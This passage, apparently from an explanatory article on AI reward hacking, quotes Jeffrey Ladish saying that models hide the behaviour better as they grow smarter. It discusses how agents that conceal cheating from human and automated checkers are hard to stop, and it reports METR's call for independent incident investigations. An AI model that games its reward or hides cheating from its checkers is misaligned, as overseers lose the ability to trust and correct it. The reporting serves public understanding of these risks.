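Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, compares fighting reward hacking to whack-a-mole. Developers suppress the behaviour, but models get better at hiding it as they become smarter, he says in La Nación's *Por qué algunos modelos de IA mienten y hacen trampa*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

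The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because the Singapore writers were judging past incidents and Christiano was mainly judging future systems. Ordinary security and attentive managers can stop an agent that leaves obvious traces for weeks. They are much less certain to stop one that hides its cheating from the people and programs checking it, and nobody has yet shown that any method works against that. What is missing is therefore mostly adoption of existing safeguards for the systems companies had in the summer of 2026, and increasingly research for the systems they hope to build next.

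The Decoder reported that after the attack, METR called for independent investigations of such incidents to assess whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and did not assess its planned repairs, which were outside the scope of their visit.
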